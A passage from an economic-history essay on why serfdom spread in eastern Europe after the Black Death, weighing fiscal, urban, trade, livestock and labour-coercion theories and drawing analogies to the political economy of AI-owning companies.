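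A ruler who needed money for war might accept all of this. Wars became much more expensive in this period. Between 1572 and 1576, Spain's rulers spent about one and a half times their total revenue on war, even with silver from the Americas. A king could look for funds from merchants, foreign bankers, customs duties, colonies or the Catholic Church. If these couldn't supply enough, he had to turn to his nobles, who could demand serfdom in return. On Peters's account, lords everywhere wanted much the same law after the plague, and they got it where the ruler had no other source of enough money.

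### Poland, England and Aragon

Poland is her clearest example. Under the Statutes of Nieszawa of 1454, the king needed the nobles' consent to raise taxes, and they usually gave it only for short periods. He occasionally borrowed from merchants but never established a regular public debt. In 1496 a treaty with the Ottoman Empire was about to expire, and Poland needed at least 40,000 soldiers to deter an attack. The king could not afford to hire them, so he asked the nobles to serve in person. In return they made him accept the Statute of Piotrków, which began to bind the peasants. By 1520, five more serfdom laws had followed.

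English kings also needed parliament's consent for new taxes, but they had other sources of money. After the plague, duties on exported wool supplied at least half of their revenue, and they could borrow from Italian banks and later from English merchants. In 1427 the crown stopped prosecuting employers who broke the labour laws, despite the nobles' objections. Peters thinks the crown's reluctance to enforce the old laws or pass new ones let competition for workers finish off serfdom.

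In Aragon, the peasants themselves offered the king money. Lords in Catalonia had responded to the labour shortage by raising the price a peasant paid for permission to leave and by adding other charges, which became known as the "bad customs". Peasants formed syndicates to raise money and lobby the king, and in 1448 King Alfonso legally recognised the syndicates. When the Corts, the parliament that represented the nobles, protested, he dissolved it. He was fighting a war in Italy, for which the Corts had offered him 30,000 florins and the syndicates 100,000.

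Alfonso suspended the bad customs, restored them and suspended them again, collecting money from both peasants and lords, but he did not free the peasants. When King Juan later fought a civil war against the nobles, the peasants raised a militia for him, and serfdom stopped operating in practice. Juan also had French military aid and loans from Italy and from the merchants of Barcelona. In 1480 the Corts offered 300,000 pounds for the full restoration of serfdom to the crown, which then changed sides. The peasants revolted again. A settlement in 1486 freed them, but they had to pay the king 50,000 pounds for the damage.

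Peters explains this by alternative sources of money, which is partly right. But the peasants won even though the nobles had offered, in the last round, six times what the peasants eventually paid. The peasants' money brought them to the king's attention, and only a second armed revolt made the concession permanent.

### How well the numbers support the theory

Peters tested her argument on every sovereign state she could identify between 1400 and 1799. She treated a state as able to borrow if it had ever taken out a long-term loan, and counted each state once for every year it existed:

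| | Had borrowed before | Had never borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Years of observation | 5,858 | 60,342 |
| Years with a new serfdom law | 2 | 90 |
| Frequency | 1 in about 2,900 | 1 in about 670 |

If borrowing had made no difference, about eight of the 92 cases would have come from borrowing states. Only two did. Both were Danish laws, and the second mostly repealed the first. The other 30 borrowing states passed none.

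Much of this pattern may come from the kind of state that borrowed. Many borrowers were self-governing cities with strong merchants and no powerful landed nobility to demand serfs. They might have avoided serfdom even without borrowing. The laws also came in clusters, such as Poland's series between 1496 and 1520, so the 92 laws were not 92 independent decisions.

Her second test partly avoids this problem by looking at when credit was scarce. Defaults by major borrowers such as Spain and France made it hard for anyone to borrow. In the year of a crisis and the three years after it, states passed serfdom laws about twice as often as at other times (0.24% of cases compared with 0.11%). But wars caused many of these defaults, and war could also have led to serfdom by killing or scattering the peasants.

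Peters then looked at conditions that make lenders willing to lend. She scored how tightly the law bound peasants in each territory, from 0 for no serfdom to 7 for no freedom to move and heavy labour duties, and measured how the score changed from one century to the next. This gave her 98 or 135 observations, depending on how she handled missing records. A one-unit improvement in the legal protection of merchants' capital went with a score 1.8 to 3.0 points lower. A one-unit increase in the formal limits on the ruler's power went with a score 2.5 to 5.2 points higher. Three of the four estimates in each range were statistically significant.

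The second result counts against the assumption that limits on a ruler protect ordinary people. In much of Europe, nobles controlled those limits and used them to get serfs. The first result is less secure. When Peters restricted the analysis to places where peasants had been mostly free a century earlier, the link with merchants' protection became much weaker, and none of the four estimates was statistically significant at the usual level. Her evidence on borrowing conditions may therefore do more to explain why serfdom became harsher than why it began.

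Her last test concerns the Holy Roman Empire, the patchwork of mostly German states where the Reformation started. The Catholic Church often helped pay for the wars of loyal rulers. In Bavaria, Duke Albert V and a later successor used Church money to drive out Lutheran nobles, and did not impose serfdom. Protestant princes could seize Church land, but most spent the proceeds quickly. By 1700 about 27% of the Protestant territories had some form of serfdom, compared with less than 10% of the Catholic ones. During the seventeenth century about 13% of the Protestant territories made serfdom harsher, and no Catholic territory did.

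The difference in how many territories had serfdom at all could be due to chance, since it falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Geography is a bigger concern. Peters notes that territories close to Wittenberg, Martin Luther's university town, were more likely to turn Protestant. Wittenberg stands on the Elbe, so the early Protestant territories partly overlapped with the regions where serfdom spread for other reasons. Outside the Empire, Catholic Poland imposed serfdom and Protestant England did not.

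The cases are more convincing than the statistics because they show rulers agreeing to serfdom in exchange for military support, and refusing it when they had other sources of money. The statistics show that this pattern was common but don't rule out other causes.

### Refuge and credit in the towns

A rival explanation, which Brenner doubted, is that strong towns protected peasants by sheltering runaways. Dittmar and Bosshart have the most detailed evidence, from more than 2,000 German-speaking towns between 1200 and 1700. Construction and manufacturing followed similar trends on both sides of the Elbe until the plague. Afterwards, they fell by about a third in the eastern towns, relative to earlier trends and to the West.

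They trace the difference to how the towns had gained self-government. Eastern princes had founded many towns from a common template and granted them self-government, whereas western townspeople had more often won it for themselves. This made little economic difference until after the plague, when towns and lords came into conflict and eastern rulers tried to take back what they had granted.

The timing favours this explanation. The towns began to diverge in the fourteenth century and the serfdom laws came mostly in the sixteenth, so the decline of eastern towns could have caused the laws, but not the other way round. Evidence from the Baltics also supports the view that escape routes mattered. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, finds that plagues there led lords to use more coercion, especially where peasants had few alternatives.

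Peters accepts much of this but thinks towns mattered even more as a source of money. The two roles are hard to separate, since a town rich enough to lend to a king was usually a good place to look for work. A poor town that welcomed migrants, or a rich one that kept them out, would have played only one of these roles. Brenner found that many guilds kept newcomers out, which makes the money explanation somewhat more plausible. Peters's figures suggest that areas with large towns had less serfdom, but they do not consistently show that serfdom increased when towns shrank.

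### The Baltic grain trade

An older explanation is that western Europe's demand for grain created the second serfdom. Eastern landowners could profit by shipping rye through Baltic ports, so they expanded their own farms and made peasants work on them.

Peters objects that in many areas the export trade was older than serfdom, and that in others lords sold most of their grain locally. She also argues that the most productive estates were the most likely to export and could best afford to pay for labour. Dittmar and Bosshart add that eastern towns began to fall behind about a century before demand shifted toward eastern farm products. They find the same gap among towns near the Elbe with similar access to transport.

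Although these are good reasons to doubt that trade caused the split between East and West, trade may help explain its timing, which is the weakest part of Peters's account. She says nobles wanted serfs because low grain prices were ruining them, yet most of the laws came in the sixteenth century, when prices were rising. By then landowners had a more ordinary motive, since more unpaid labour meant more grain to sell. Guzowski's pollen evidence fits this, as grain pollen in Great Poland, a region of western Poland, rose markedly at the start of the early modern period, when farmers grew more for export. Exports may have made forced labour more profitable, while the ruler's finances decided whether lords could get the law they wanted.

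### Cattle and sheep

In *Shocking Contrasts*, the political scientist Rogowski (2022) looks instead at how lords could respond to a shortage of workers. When something becomes scarce, he argues, people first try to use less of it. If that fails, they may move to where it is easier to get, or adopt technology that reduces the need for it. They normally turn to force only when none of these is possible, because force is expensive.

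Western lords could easily use less labour by turning fields into pasture and selling wool, meat and cheese. Grain needs people to plough, sow, weed and harvest, whereas a few herders can look after a large flock. These lords complained about wages and passed laws against them, but they could manage without cheap labour. Rogowski (2023), in *Exogenous Loss of Labor*, argues that eastern lords could not, because the soil and climate beyond a line just west of the Elbe were mostly unsuitable for this kind of livestock farming. He finds that in Prussia, estates worked by serfs were more common where the land was less suitable for animals.

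This theory is attractive because soil and climate predate serfdom, so serfdom cannot have caused them. But Rogowski assumes that plague cut Europe's population by about two-thirds by 1420. If Poland lost far fewer people, its lords had no such shock to adjust to. The pollen evidence also shows little sign of a general move to livestock in the west. Izdebski and colleagues found only one region, south-western Germany, where grain declined and herding increased by statistically significant amounts. But they had too few sites to include most of England or the Low Countries, and England is where the evidence for a switch to sheep is best known.

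The third difficulty is that Rogowski sees a sharp natural boundary close to the Elbe, while Dittmar and Bosshart treat the land on either side of the river as similar. Their results for towns hold when they allow for differences in agricultural potential. But land can be equally good for farming in general and still differ in how well it suits livestock, so both could be right. Comparing livestock suitability and serfdom village by village on both sides of the river would be a better test than either has made.

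### Funding and substitutes in an AI economy

In Peters's theory, it matters how many independent sources of money and military support a government has. If a few companies produced most of a country's taxable income and also supplied the AI that its armed forces relied on, a government facing war would be in much the same position as the Polish king in 1496. The companies would have no use for serfs, but they might ask for lower taxes, protection from competitors or immunity from lawsuits. Unlike the Polish king, a modern government can borrow from lenders all over the world, but lenders want to know where future revenue will come from, and most of it would come from the same companies.

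Several competing companies, or a large public stake in them, would leave a government freer to refuse. The English crown's wool duties are an encouraging precedent, because they came from a trade that needed relatively little labour and still made the king less dependent on the lords. Aragon is less encouraging, because its peasants could offer 100,000 florins thanks to the money they earned from their work, while people who lived on government payments could offer a government only money it had given them.

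Rogowski's theory supports the fear of neglect rather than of bondage. A lord who could replace his tenants with sheep had little reason to keep them on the land, and machines would be a better substitute for workers than sheep were for tenants.

AI would also change who has reason to resist the market. After the plague, the market hurt lords, who used law and force against it. Broad automation would hurt workers instead. They might find jobs in which customers prefer a person, move to less automated countries, or benefit from tools that made their work more useful. If those options ran out, Rogowski's reasoning implies that they would turn to politics, where their success would depend on the power they already had. Medieval lords had seats in parliament, armed followers and a king who needed them. Workers in a democracy would have the vote and far greater numbers, but they would need to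 use that vote before the government came to depend on the owners of the machines.

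## Whether elites can act together against ordinary people

After the plague, lords could not stop competing for one another's workers, so they asked their rulers to hold wages down. The owners of AI might also struggle to keep to a common policy, although they would not need to agree about wages.

### Why lords bid against one another

Game theorists call the lords' problem a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other side does, yet both would be better off if both kept it. Imagine two lords with neighbouring estates and too few peasants. Each can keep to the old wage or offer more to attract the other's people. The table gives invented yearly profits, with the first lord's profit first:

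| | Second lord keeps to the old wage | Second lord bids |
|---|---|---|
| **First lord keeps to the old wage** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| **First lord bids** | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

If the second lord keeps to the old wage, the first earns 13 instead of 10 by bidding. If the second lord bids, the first earns 7 instead of 4 by bidding. The first lord therefore bids in either case, and so does the second. They end up with 7 each instead of 10, and the peasants get better pay.

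Lords who expect to be neighbours for decades might avoid this. A lord who bids gains 3 this year, but loses 3 in every later year if his neighbour bids in return. A few employers who know one another can keep up a pact not to bid. From about 2005 to 2009, Apple, Google and several other technology companies agreed not to recruit one another's engineers, and their chief executives complained to each other when a recruiter broke the rule. The US Justice Department ended the agreements in 2010. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle the engineers' claims.

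Medieval lords were far more numerous, and Peters gives two further reasons why they could not rely on the threat of retaliation. First, a lord with better land could pay wages his neighbours could not match, so he had little to gain from holding back. He might even profit from ruining them, because he could take over their estates if they went bankrupt. Second, the king also owned land and had his own reasons to want rival lords poorer.

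A ruler could deter lords from bidding by fining those who do. With a fine of 5, a lord who bids earns 8 instead of the 10 he would get by keeping to the old wage, or 2 instead of 4, so both lords keep the agreement. But a lord who thinks there is less than a three-in-five chance of having to pay the fine will still bid.

Writing about Eastern Europe and the Middle East, Peters (2010) argued in *Labor Markets After the Black Death* that lords colluded more easily where peasants had few towns to move to and where the danger of attack made peasants look to a landlord for protection. Landlords in the Middle East also held estates in several districts, so one who broke an agreement in one district could presumably expect the others to retaliate in all of them.

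### A law against paying too much

England's rulers tried to impose the missing penalty. On 18 June 1349, with the plague still spreading and the harvest approaching, Edward III issued the Ordinance of Labourers. According to the text the Ames Foundation reprints, anyone under sixty who was fit to work and had no land, trade or craft had to serve whoever asked, at the wages customary in 1346–47 or a few years earlier. Lords had first claim on their own tenants and serfs, but could keep no more of them than they needed.

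The ordinance also punished employers who competed for workers. Anyone who hired a worker who had left another master early could go to prison, as could the worker. An employer who paid or promised more than the old wage owed double what he had paid or promised. Lords of manors and towns, who could best afford to outbid other employers, owed treble.

Parliament added detail in February 1351 with the Statute of Labourers, after complaints that workers were demanding two or three times their former pay. In the version translated in *The Statute of Labourers, 1351*, on a University of Missouri–St. Louis website with commentary, the statute set maximum rates for many jobs, such as five pence an acre for mowers and three pence a day for master carpenters. Servants had to accept hiring by the year, not by the day, and could not leave their village for the summer if it had work for them at the legal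 wage. Farm workers had to carry their tools openly to market towns and find employers in a public place, where others could hear what wage they agreed. They also had to swear twice a year to obey, and every village had to build stocks for those who refused.

The commentary adds that wage restraint suited small county landowners at the expense of workers and also of great magnates, who had reserves of capital. This split resembles the one in Russia between rich landowners and lesser nobles.

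### Whom the courts punished

The new law had some success at first. Royal justices were to sit in every county at least four times a year, and in 1352 they collected more than £84 in fines in the town of Colchester alone. For a few years communities could use the fines to reduce their own taxes, so villagers gained by reporting a neighbour who earned too much. The crown withdrew this incentive in the late 1350s, and enforcement weakened at about the same time. Plague returned in 1361 and made workers even scarcer.

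Bailey (2025), in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*, used court records to find out who enforced the law and against whom. In the royal courts, he reports, juries accused many people of taking high wages but few of luring workers away from other employers:

| Royal courts | People accused | Taking high wages | Luring workers away |
|---|---|---|---|
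| Cheshire, 1356–59 | 81 | 72% | 4% |
| Suffolk, 1361–64, and Norfolk, 1375–78 | 693 | 68% | 4% |
| Lincolnshire, 1360–75 | 197 | 29% | 6% |
| Lincolnshire, 1381–96 | 171 | 25% | 12% |

Most of the others had left their work early, gone elsewhere for the harvest or charged too much for goods. The courts mainly punished peasants who accepted better offers. Many lords paid more than the legal wage or added food and drink, but juries rarely brought them before the justices, so a lord could reasonably expect to get away with bidding for workers.

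Many employers who lost workers sued privately. Bailey's sample from the Court of Common Pleas, a royal court in Westminster, covers one law term in each of five years between 1355 and 1375. It contains 983 cases under the labour laws, and in 366 of them an employer accused a rival of taking his worker. These suits made up 59% of the cases in 1355 but about a third in later years. Bailey suggests that employers had hoped for compensation from their rivals and learned that they would seldom get it.

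The same kinds of employer both brought suits and were accused of poaching workers. Where the records give an occupation, parish priests and chaplains brought a fifth of the suits and made up a third of the rivals accused of poaching. Employers sometimes competed for workers within a single village. A Lincolnshire jury quoted in UMSL said that in May 1374 John Gale enticed a servant away from Walter Hardegray of Edlington and put him to work in the same village for thirteen shillings and fourpence a year, with food and other goods.

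Lords could also have used their own manor courts against workers who broke the statute. Bailey examined eight manors, most belonging to powerful lords who depended on hired labour. Seven recorded no public prosecution under the statute in the second half of the century. The eighth, Brandon in Suffolk, fined a few people for leaving at harvest time. The borough court at Colchester had only five cases in twelve years of records.

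Bailey concludes that employers were divided, though historians have often described the statute as uniting employers of every rank against workers. Most employers were craftsmen, traders and better-off peasants, including some serfs, rather than lords, and the law relied on unpaid local jurors to report offenders. He also points to a 1363 law restricting what farm workers and others could wear and eat. Parliament repealed it within two years, which suggests that some of the elite disliked regulating ordinary people's lives so closely.

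The lack of labour law cases in the manor courts has other possible explanations. As Bailey acknowledges, employers may have supported the law but feared the trouble that enforcing it would cause in their own villages. Some lords may also have found it simpler to leave such cases to the royal justices, few of whose records survive. The suits for poaching workers are better evidence of division among employers, because they show some breaking the agreement and others objecting.

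### How long the wage cap held

A complaint reproduced in UMSL's *Contemporary Complaints about “Strivings against the statute”* describes much the same problem as the payoff table. According to the complaint, servants fled to places where their masters could not find them, and new employers hired them at once, at wages so high that other servants had a strong reason to leave too.

Figures by the historian Rodney Hilton, which the Ames Foundation also reprints, suggest that the law delayed wage rises for a while. They give the piece rate for threshing and winnowing on the bishop of Winchester's estates, and an index of how much wheat a farm labourer's pay would buy:

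| | Piece rate in pence | Pay measured in wheat (1300–09 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1320–39 | 4.78 | 140 |
| 1340–59 | 5.12 | 148 |
| 1360–79 | 6.55 | 159 |
| 1380–99 | 7.22 | 235 |

The piece rate rose by only 7% between the first two periods, though nearly half of the second period came before the plague. It then rose by 28% in the 1360s and 1370s. The large gain in purchasing power came after 1380, more because grain was cheap than because money wages rose. The statute may therefore have cost workers some pay for about a decade, but it could not hold wages at their old level.

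Parliament kept trying to make the labour laws work, and about a third of all parliaments between 1351 and 1400 discussed them. Peters describes the change of 1427 as exempting employers from prosecution for paying too much. freemasonry.bcy.ca's *British Ordinance of Laborers*, a chronology based on an old history of the masons, instead lists that year's act as giving local justices the power to set wages. The act could have done both. If Peters is right, the crown had formally removed the fine on lords who bid for workers, which few of them had ever had to pay.

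### When a shortage is too large to police

The political scientists Daniel Gingerich and Jan Vogler have developed a general theory of the lords' problem. They argue that a severe loss of workers breaks an agreement among lords, while a mild loss does not and may even strengthen coercion.

They give two reasons. When workers are desperately scarce, one more worker may determine whether a lord can harvest his crop before it rots, so he gains much more by poaching workers. If this raises the gain from bidding in the table from 3 to 8, even a fine of 5 that he was certain to pay would no longer stop him. Guarding peasants also becomes more expensive per head, because a lord needs much the same bailiffs and courts for fifty peasants as for a hundred, and the peasants have more to gain by running away. After a mild loss of workers, poaching and running away are less tempting and lords can still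 afford the guards, so they can keep wages down.

Peasants gained freedom in western regions where the plague killed very many people, but Klein and Ogilvie found more forced labour in Bohemian villages where workers were scarcer. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true if, as Gingerich and Vogler would say, modest differences in scarcity make coercion more attractive while a collapse in the number of workers makes it unworkable.

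Two cases that Scheidel describes fit this pattern less well. After the plague reached Egypt, its Mamluk rulers, a military elite, used violence to try to make peasants pay the old rents. In central Mexico, repeated epidemics killed a huge part of the population in the sixteenth century, yet Spanish colonists suppressed workers' bargaining power for much of that century. Real wages rose steeply only in the seventeenth century, once these controls had loosened. In both cases, coercion lasted for decades despite severe population losses. The size of a labour shortage therefore seems to matter most where lords have to police one another, since a ruling group with its own soldiers and a common policy can withstand a much larger shortage.

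### Plague and politics in Germany

Gingerich and Vogler tested their theory in the German-speaking lands, where the severity of the plague varied widely and no central government imposed the same institutions everywhere. They scored each place's exposure to the Black Death by adding up the recorded death rates in towns, weighting nearby towns heavily and distant ones very little. They used a regional score because workers can move. A village that lost half its people could recruit replacements if the surrounding country had escaped the plague, but not if its neighbours had suffered as badly.

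They then compared places with high and low scores, adjusting for how urban each area was in 1300, its elevation, and its distance from ports, trading cities, large rivers and the sea. These adjustments matter because trade spread the plague and could also have changed politics in other ways.

Gingerich and Vogler's earliest evidence comes from 325 towns. Those with greater exposure were more likely to introduce elections for mayors, councils or other offices between 1300 and 1500, though usually only men with property could vote. The result weakened when they added controls, partly because they had full data for fewer towns, and in two versions it only just reached or fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

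In Prussia in 1816, areas with greater exposure had a smaller proportion of farms above about 190 acres and fewer agricultural servants relative to their population. For later periods Gingerich and Vogler report how much an outcome changed when exposure was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between a district and the average:

| Outcome | Difference where exposure was higher |
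|---|---|
| Inequality of landholding, late nineteenth century (on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.042–0.061 lower |
| Conservative Party vote, 1871 | 10.6–14.1 percentage points lower |
| Nazi vote, 1930 | 1.7–2.8 percentage points lower |
| Nazi vote, July 1932 | 3.4–8.8 percentage points lower |

The Conservative Party of 1871 defended the privileges of landed families and opposed popular democracy, and landowners often pressed their workers to vote for it. Gingerich and Vogler also counted formal disputes over the conduct of elections between 1871 and 1912. Their estimates imply 16–27% fewer disputes for each standard deviation of exposure to the plague. They conclude that where the plague had ended serfdom early, people owned more of the land, had more experience running their own affairs, and were freer to ignore a landlord's instructions about how to vote.

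These are large effects for an event five centuries earlier, but neighbouring districts resemble one another in many ways, which is a well-known reason for caution. The German north-east had little recorded plague, large estates and many Conservative voters, but it also had different soils, a different history of settlement and towns that owed their self-government to princes. Dozens of districts there may provide little more evidence than one. The economist Morgan Kelly replaced the historical causes in well-known studies of this kind with invented patterns that varied smoothly across the map, and found that the invented patterns often predicted modern outcomes about as well.

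To deal with this, Gingerich and Vogler compared districts that had lain within the same political borders before the plague, compared districts within arbitrary blocks of territory, and adjusted for whether a district was Prussian and how many Catholics lived there. Their main results for the nineteenth century held. Their results on Nazi voting are less convincing because the main estimates for 1930 and 1932 do not adjust for religion, and Catholics were much less likely than Protestants to vote for the Nazis.

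Death tolls in the East are disputed, so a low score there may also partly reflect missing records. The towns near the Elbe that Dittmar and Bosshart studied diverged despite similar exposure to plague. The evidence from German-speaking Europe makes it plausible that a large labour shortage weakened lords for centuries, but we cannot tell from it how much of the difference between regions the shortage caused.

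### What rivals would want from people they do not employ

The rivalry between lords helped peasants because each lord wanted their work. If machines do that work more cheaply, the machines' owners will have no wages to hold down and no workers to poach. They may compete fiercely for computer chips, electricity or government contracts, but that competition would not raise the price of ordinary people's labour. A severe shock broke up the lords' agreement to hold down wages, but the machines' owners would not need such an agreement.

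Rivalry among elites could still help ordinary people who had something other than labour that the rivals wanted. Most importantly, politicians need votes. Companies need customers, although people without wages can buy things only if they have money from another source. Companies may also need nearby residents' consent to build data centres.

The lords' game can apply to political parties. Suppose two parties both take donations from the owners of AI, and both would keep the money if neither promised to tax those owners. A party that promised voters a share of the owners' income would beat one that didn't, so both have a reason to bid for voters, as lords once bid for peasants.

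But two large parties are more like Apple and Google than like hundreds of medieval lords, because they know each other well and each can see at once what the other has promised. Donors can also punish a party that breaks the agreement by paying for its opponent's campaign. The agreement would be hardest to keep where new parties can easily win seats, since an outsider with no donors to lose could make the promise instead.

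### Did competition between elites widen the vote?

The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that elites sometimes gave other people the vote for their own benefit, without any threat of revolt. When few people can vote, a politician can win an election by handing favours to just over half of them. As the number of voters grows, the favours become too small to matter, and the politician does better by offering something useful to everybody.

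An invented example shows why people who already had the vote might want to extend it. A town has £100 to spend and 100 voters. A candidate can promise about £2 each to 51 of them, or build sewers worth £1.50 to every resident. The £2 promise wins because 51 people prefer £2 to £1.50. But voters get only £1 each on average, and none of them knows in advance who will be in the majority. If 1,000 people can vote, the same £100 gives a majority of 501 only about 20 pence each. The sewers then win, and the original 100 voters get £1.50 each instead of an average of £1.

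Lizzeri and Persico applied the theory to nineteenth-century Britain, where fast-growing cities badly needed clean water and drains. They point out that local spending on such services grew as the electorate did.

Party rivalry also contributed to the Reform Act of 1867. In 1866 the Conservatives helped defeat a modest Liberal proposal to extend the vote. The following year they were in government without a majority, and Benjamin Disraeli accepted one amendment after another until his bill went much further than the one they had blocked. The Act roughly doubled the electorate, but the Liberals won the election of 1868.

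Critics dispute Lizzeri and Persico's account of both why existing voters widened the franchise and what followed. Many historians and economists give more weight to fear of unrest, and large crowds did demonstrate in London in 1866 and 1867. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta studied spending by English and Welsh towns and found that widening a narrow electorate was at first associated with lower spending on public amenities, which rose only once the vote had spread further. The first new voters were often small property owners, who would have had to pay for the amenities through local taxes. These findings fit badly with the idea that existing voters widened the franchise to get better public services.

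The theory is still useful for thinking about AI because it doesn't depend on anyone needing anyone else's labour. In the theory, politicians give people things to win their votes. If this was an important reason for past reforms, the loss of jobs need not end the competition for voters. But the theory assumes that rich and poor want some of the same things. Wealthy Victorians wanted sewers for everyone partly because cholera could spread from poor districts to theirs. In the future Carvalho fears, the rich would live apart and have machines to supply whatever they want, so they would have fewer reasons to pay for anything that everyone shares.

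Competition can also end with the rivals agreeing to exclude voters. In the American South from about 1890, white Democrats used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most Black men from voting, partly because the Democrats' opponents had been winning elections with Black voters' support. With AI too, a vote that rivals want gives people power only as long as the rivals cannot easily take it away.

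### The divisions over AI

The American AI industry has not acted as a single political bloc. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with commitments of more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections. The group favours a single, light national framework for regulating AI over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

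Politicians have divided too, and not only by party. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though much of the industry wanted the ban. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, over objections from some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida.

These disputes are evidence that the owners of AI do not already share a policy that governments simply carry out. The amounts spent also suggest that votes still matter to the owners, who would have little reason to spend $100 million on elections that decided nothing. But the competition is unequal, since no group of people who expect to lose their jobs could easily match a single donation of $20 million.

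The companies have also mostly fought over how strictly to regulate AI, rather than how to share the income it produces. A safety law might protect the public from dangerous systems while leaving all the profit with the owners. Rivals could keep disagreeing about safety while agreeing, without discussing it, that nobody should tax them more heavily. Major parties competing to offer voters a share of AI profits, and keeping that promise after an election, would be better evidence that the companies' rivalry was helping ordinary people.

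Rivalry can even weaken a company that wants to protect the public. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said its contract ruled out the same uses. But if a competitor had been willing to allow them, Anthropic would have lost a customer without preventing the surveillance or the weapons. Companies that want to refuse such work are in the lords' position, because each loses business by refusing unless the others refuse too.

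## What happens to coercion when labour loses its value

Lords who could not stop one another from raising wages could still keep labour cheap by stopping workers from leaving. But guards and bailiffs cost money, so force made sense only when the work was worth more than the cost of enforcing it. If so, people whose work nobody wants may have little to fear from forced labour. They may still have reason to fear eviction, because a lord with no use for his peasants' work could want the land they live on.

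### Why scarce workers invite bondage

The economist Evsey Domar gave the classic explanation of serfdom and slavery in 1970. His main case was Russia, which from the late fifteenth century fought wars it could not pay for out of taxes. The government gave its soldiers land instead, and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But Russia had plenty of land and few people, and peasants who disliked one landowner could move to another.

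To see why this was a problem for the landowners, suppose ten peasants each have as much land as they can farm, and each grows 10 sacks of grain. An eleventh peasant would also grow 10 sacks, so rival landowners will bid up to 10 sacks for him. Every peasant can then insist on 10, and the landowner gets nothing. On a crowded estate, the eleventh peasant might add only 3 sacks to a harvest of 87. No landowner will pay more than 3 for him, and the others have to accept the same. The eleven peasants earn 33 sacks in total, and the landowner keeps the other 57.

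Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three. The northern American colonies had free land and free farmers, but few landlords. In crowded parts of western Europe, landlords could live off free tenants. In Russia and the American South, where land was plentiful, landowners lived off serfs or slaves.

Postan had expected scarce labour to free peasants, whereas Domar expected it to give lords a reason to bind them. Domar knew that lords also needed a government willing to help, but he did not try to explain when it would be. He also could not explain why serfdom did not return to western Europe when the Black Death made land plentiful again. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, Conning turns Domar's idea into a formal model in which the outcome also depends on farming technology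 and on who owned the land at first.

The other half of Domar's argument is more relevant to AI. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, explain that where land is very scarce, an extra worker produces little more than he needs to survive. A free labourer then costs about as much as a serf, so landowners gain little or nothing from serfdom. By this reasoning, workers should be free where labour is cheap.

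### When force pays

The choice between hiring and coercion comes down to a few numbers. In this illustration, an employer can hire a free worker or force someone to work, in which case he has to pay for food and guards. The figures are invented and give the value per worker per year:

| | Worker produces | Free wage | Subsistence | Guarding | Profit from hiring | Profit from coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
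| Remote estate | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Estate near towns | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Crowded countryside | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| AI does the work more cheaply | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | −5 | −4 |

Coercion is more profitable than hiring only when the free wage is higher than the combined cost of subsistence and guarding. This is the case on a remote estate. Where there are towns nearby, runaways have somewhere to hide, which raises the cost of guarding workers enough that the employer does better to hire. Hiring is also more profitable in the crowded countryside, where wages have fallen so far that guards would cost more than they saved.

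Neither option is profitable in the last row. The free wage would fall from 6, but no employer would pay more than 1, and nobody can live on less than 2. Even a captive who never tried to escape would cost more to feed than he produced. The employer no longer has a reason to exploit this person, so he also loses his reason to keep the person alive and nearby.

As labour loses value, real economies need not follow the table's single path from bondage to freedom and then to neglect, because AI would change the value of work and workers' other options at different speeds.

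### A model with two opposing effects

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model to reconcile Domar with Postan. An employer meets a worker and chooses how much to spend on coercion, which they call "guns". The word covers armed guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly judges and anything else that makes refusing the job worse for the worker. Their model uses these quantities:

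- *a* is the worker's effort, measured as the chance that the job succeeds, and *c*(*a*) is what the effort costs her.
- *Px* is the value of a success, meaning the price *P* times the output *x*.
- *ū* is her outside option, before any punishment for leaving.
- *g* is the amount of coercion, and *ηχ*(*g*) is what it costs the employer. Each extra unit costs more than the last.

A worker who refuses the job gets *ū* − *g*, so coercion works by making her alternative worse. The employer cannot observe her effort, only whether the job succeeds. He pays her after a success and may punish her after a failure. His expected profit is

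*aPx* − *a*[(1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *ū* − *g*] − *ηχ*(*g*)

The first term is the expected value of the output. The square bracket is the smallest reward for success that will make the worker accept the job and try hard enough, and the last term is the cost of coercion. (*c*′ and *χ*′ mean the cost of a little more effort or coercion.)

One more unit of coercion lets the employer cut the reward by one unit. He pays the reward only when the job succeeds, so he saves *a* on average. He therefore adds coercion until

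*ηχ*′(*g*) = *a*

Suppose *g* units of coercion cost an employer 0.1 × *g*². An employer who wants effort of 0.8 will choose 4 units, and one who wants 0.4 will choose 2. When work is more valuable, the employer wants more effort and so chooses more coercion.

A better outside option reduces coercion, even though it makes the worker more tempted to leave. The worker needs a larger reward for success, so the employer asks for less effort. The employer then pays rewards less often and gains less from using force to reduce them.

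Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that coerced workers are worse off with a more productive employer, whereas free workers usually benefit from one. An employer who gains more from coerced labour uses more force to get it. Coerced workers therefore have reason to learn skills that would help them elsewhere, and to neglect or even sabotage their current work.

The model then adds the rest of the economy. A worker who escapes may find free work at a wage *ũ*, or fall into the hands of another coercive employer. If the chance of the latter is *γ* and employers on average use *G* units of coercion, her outside option is

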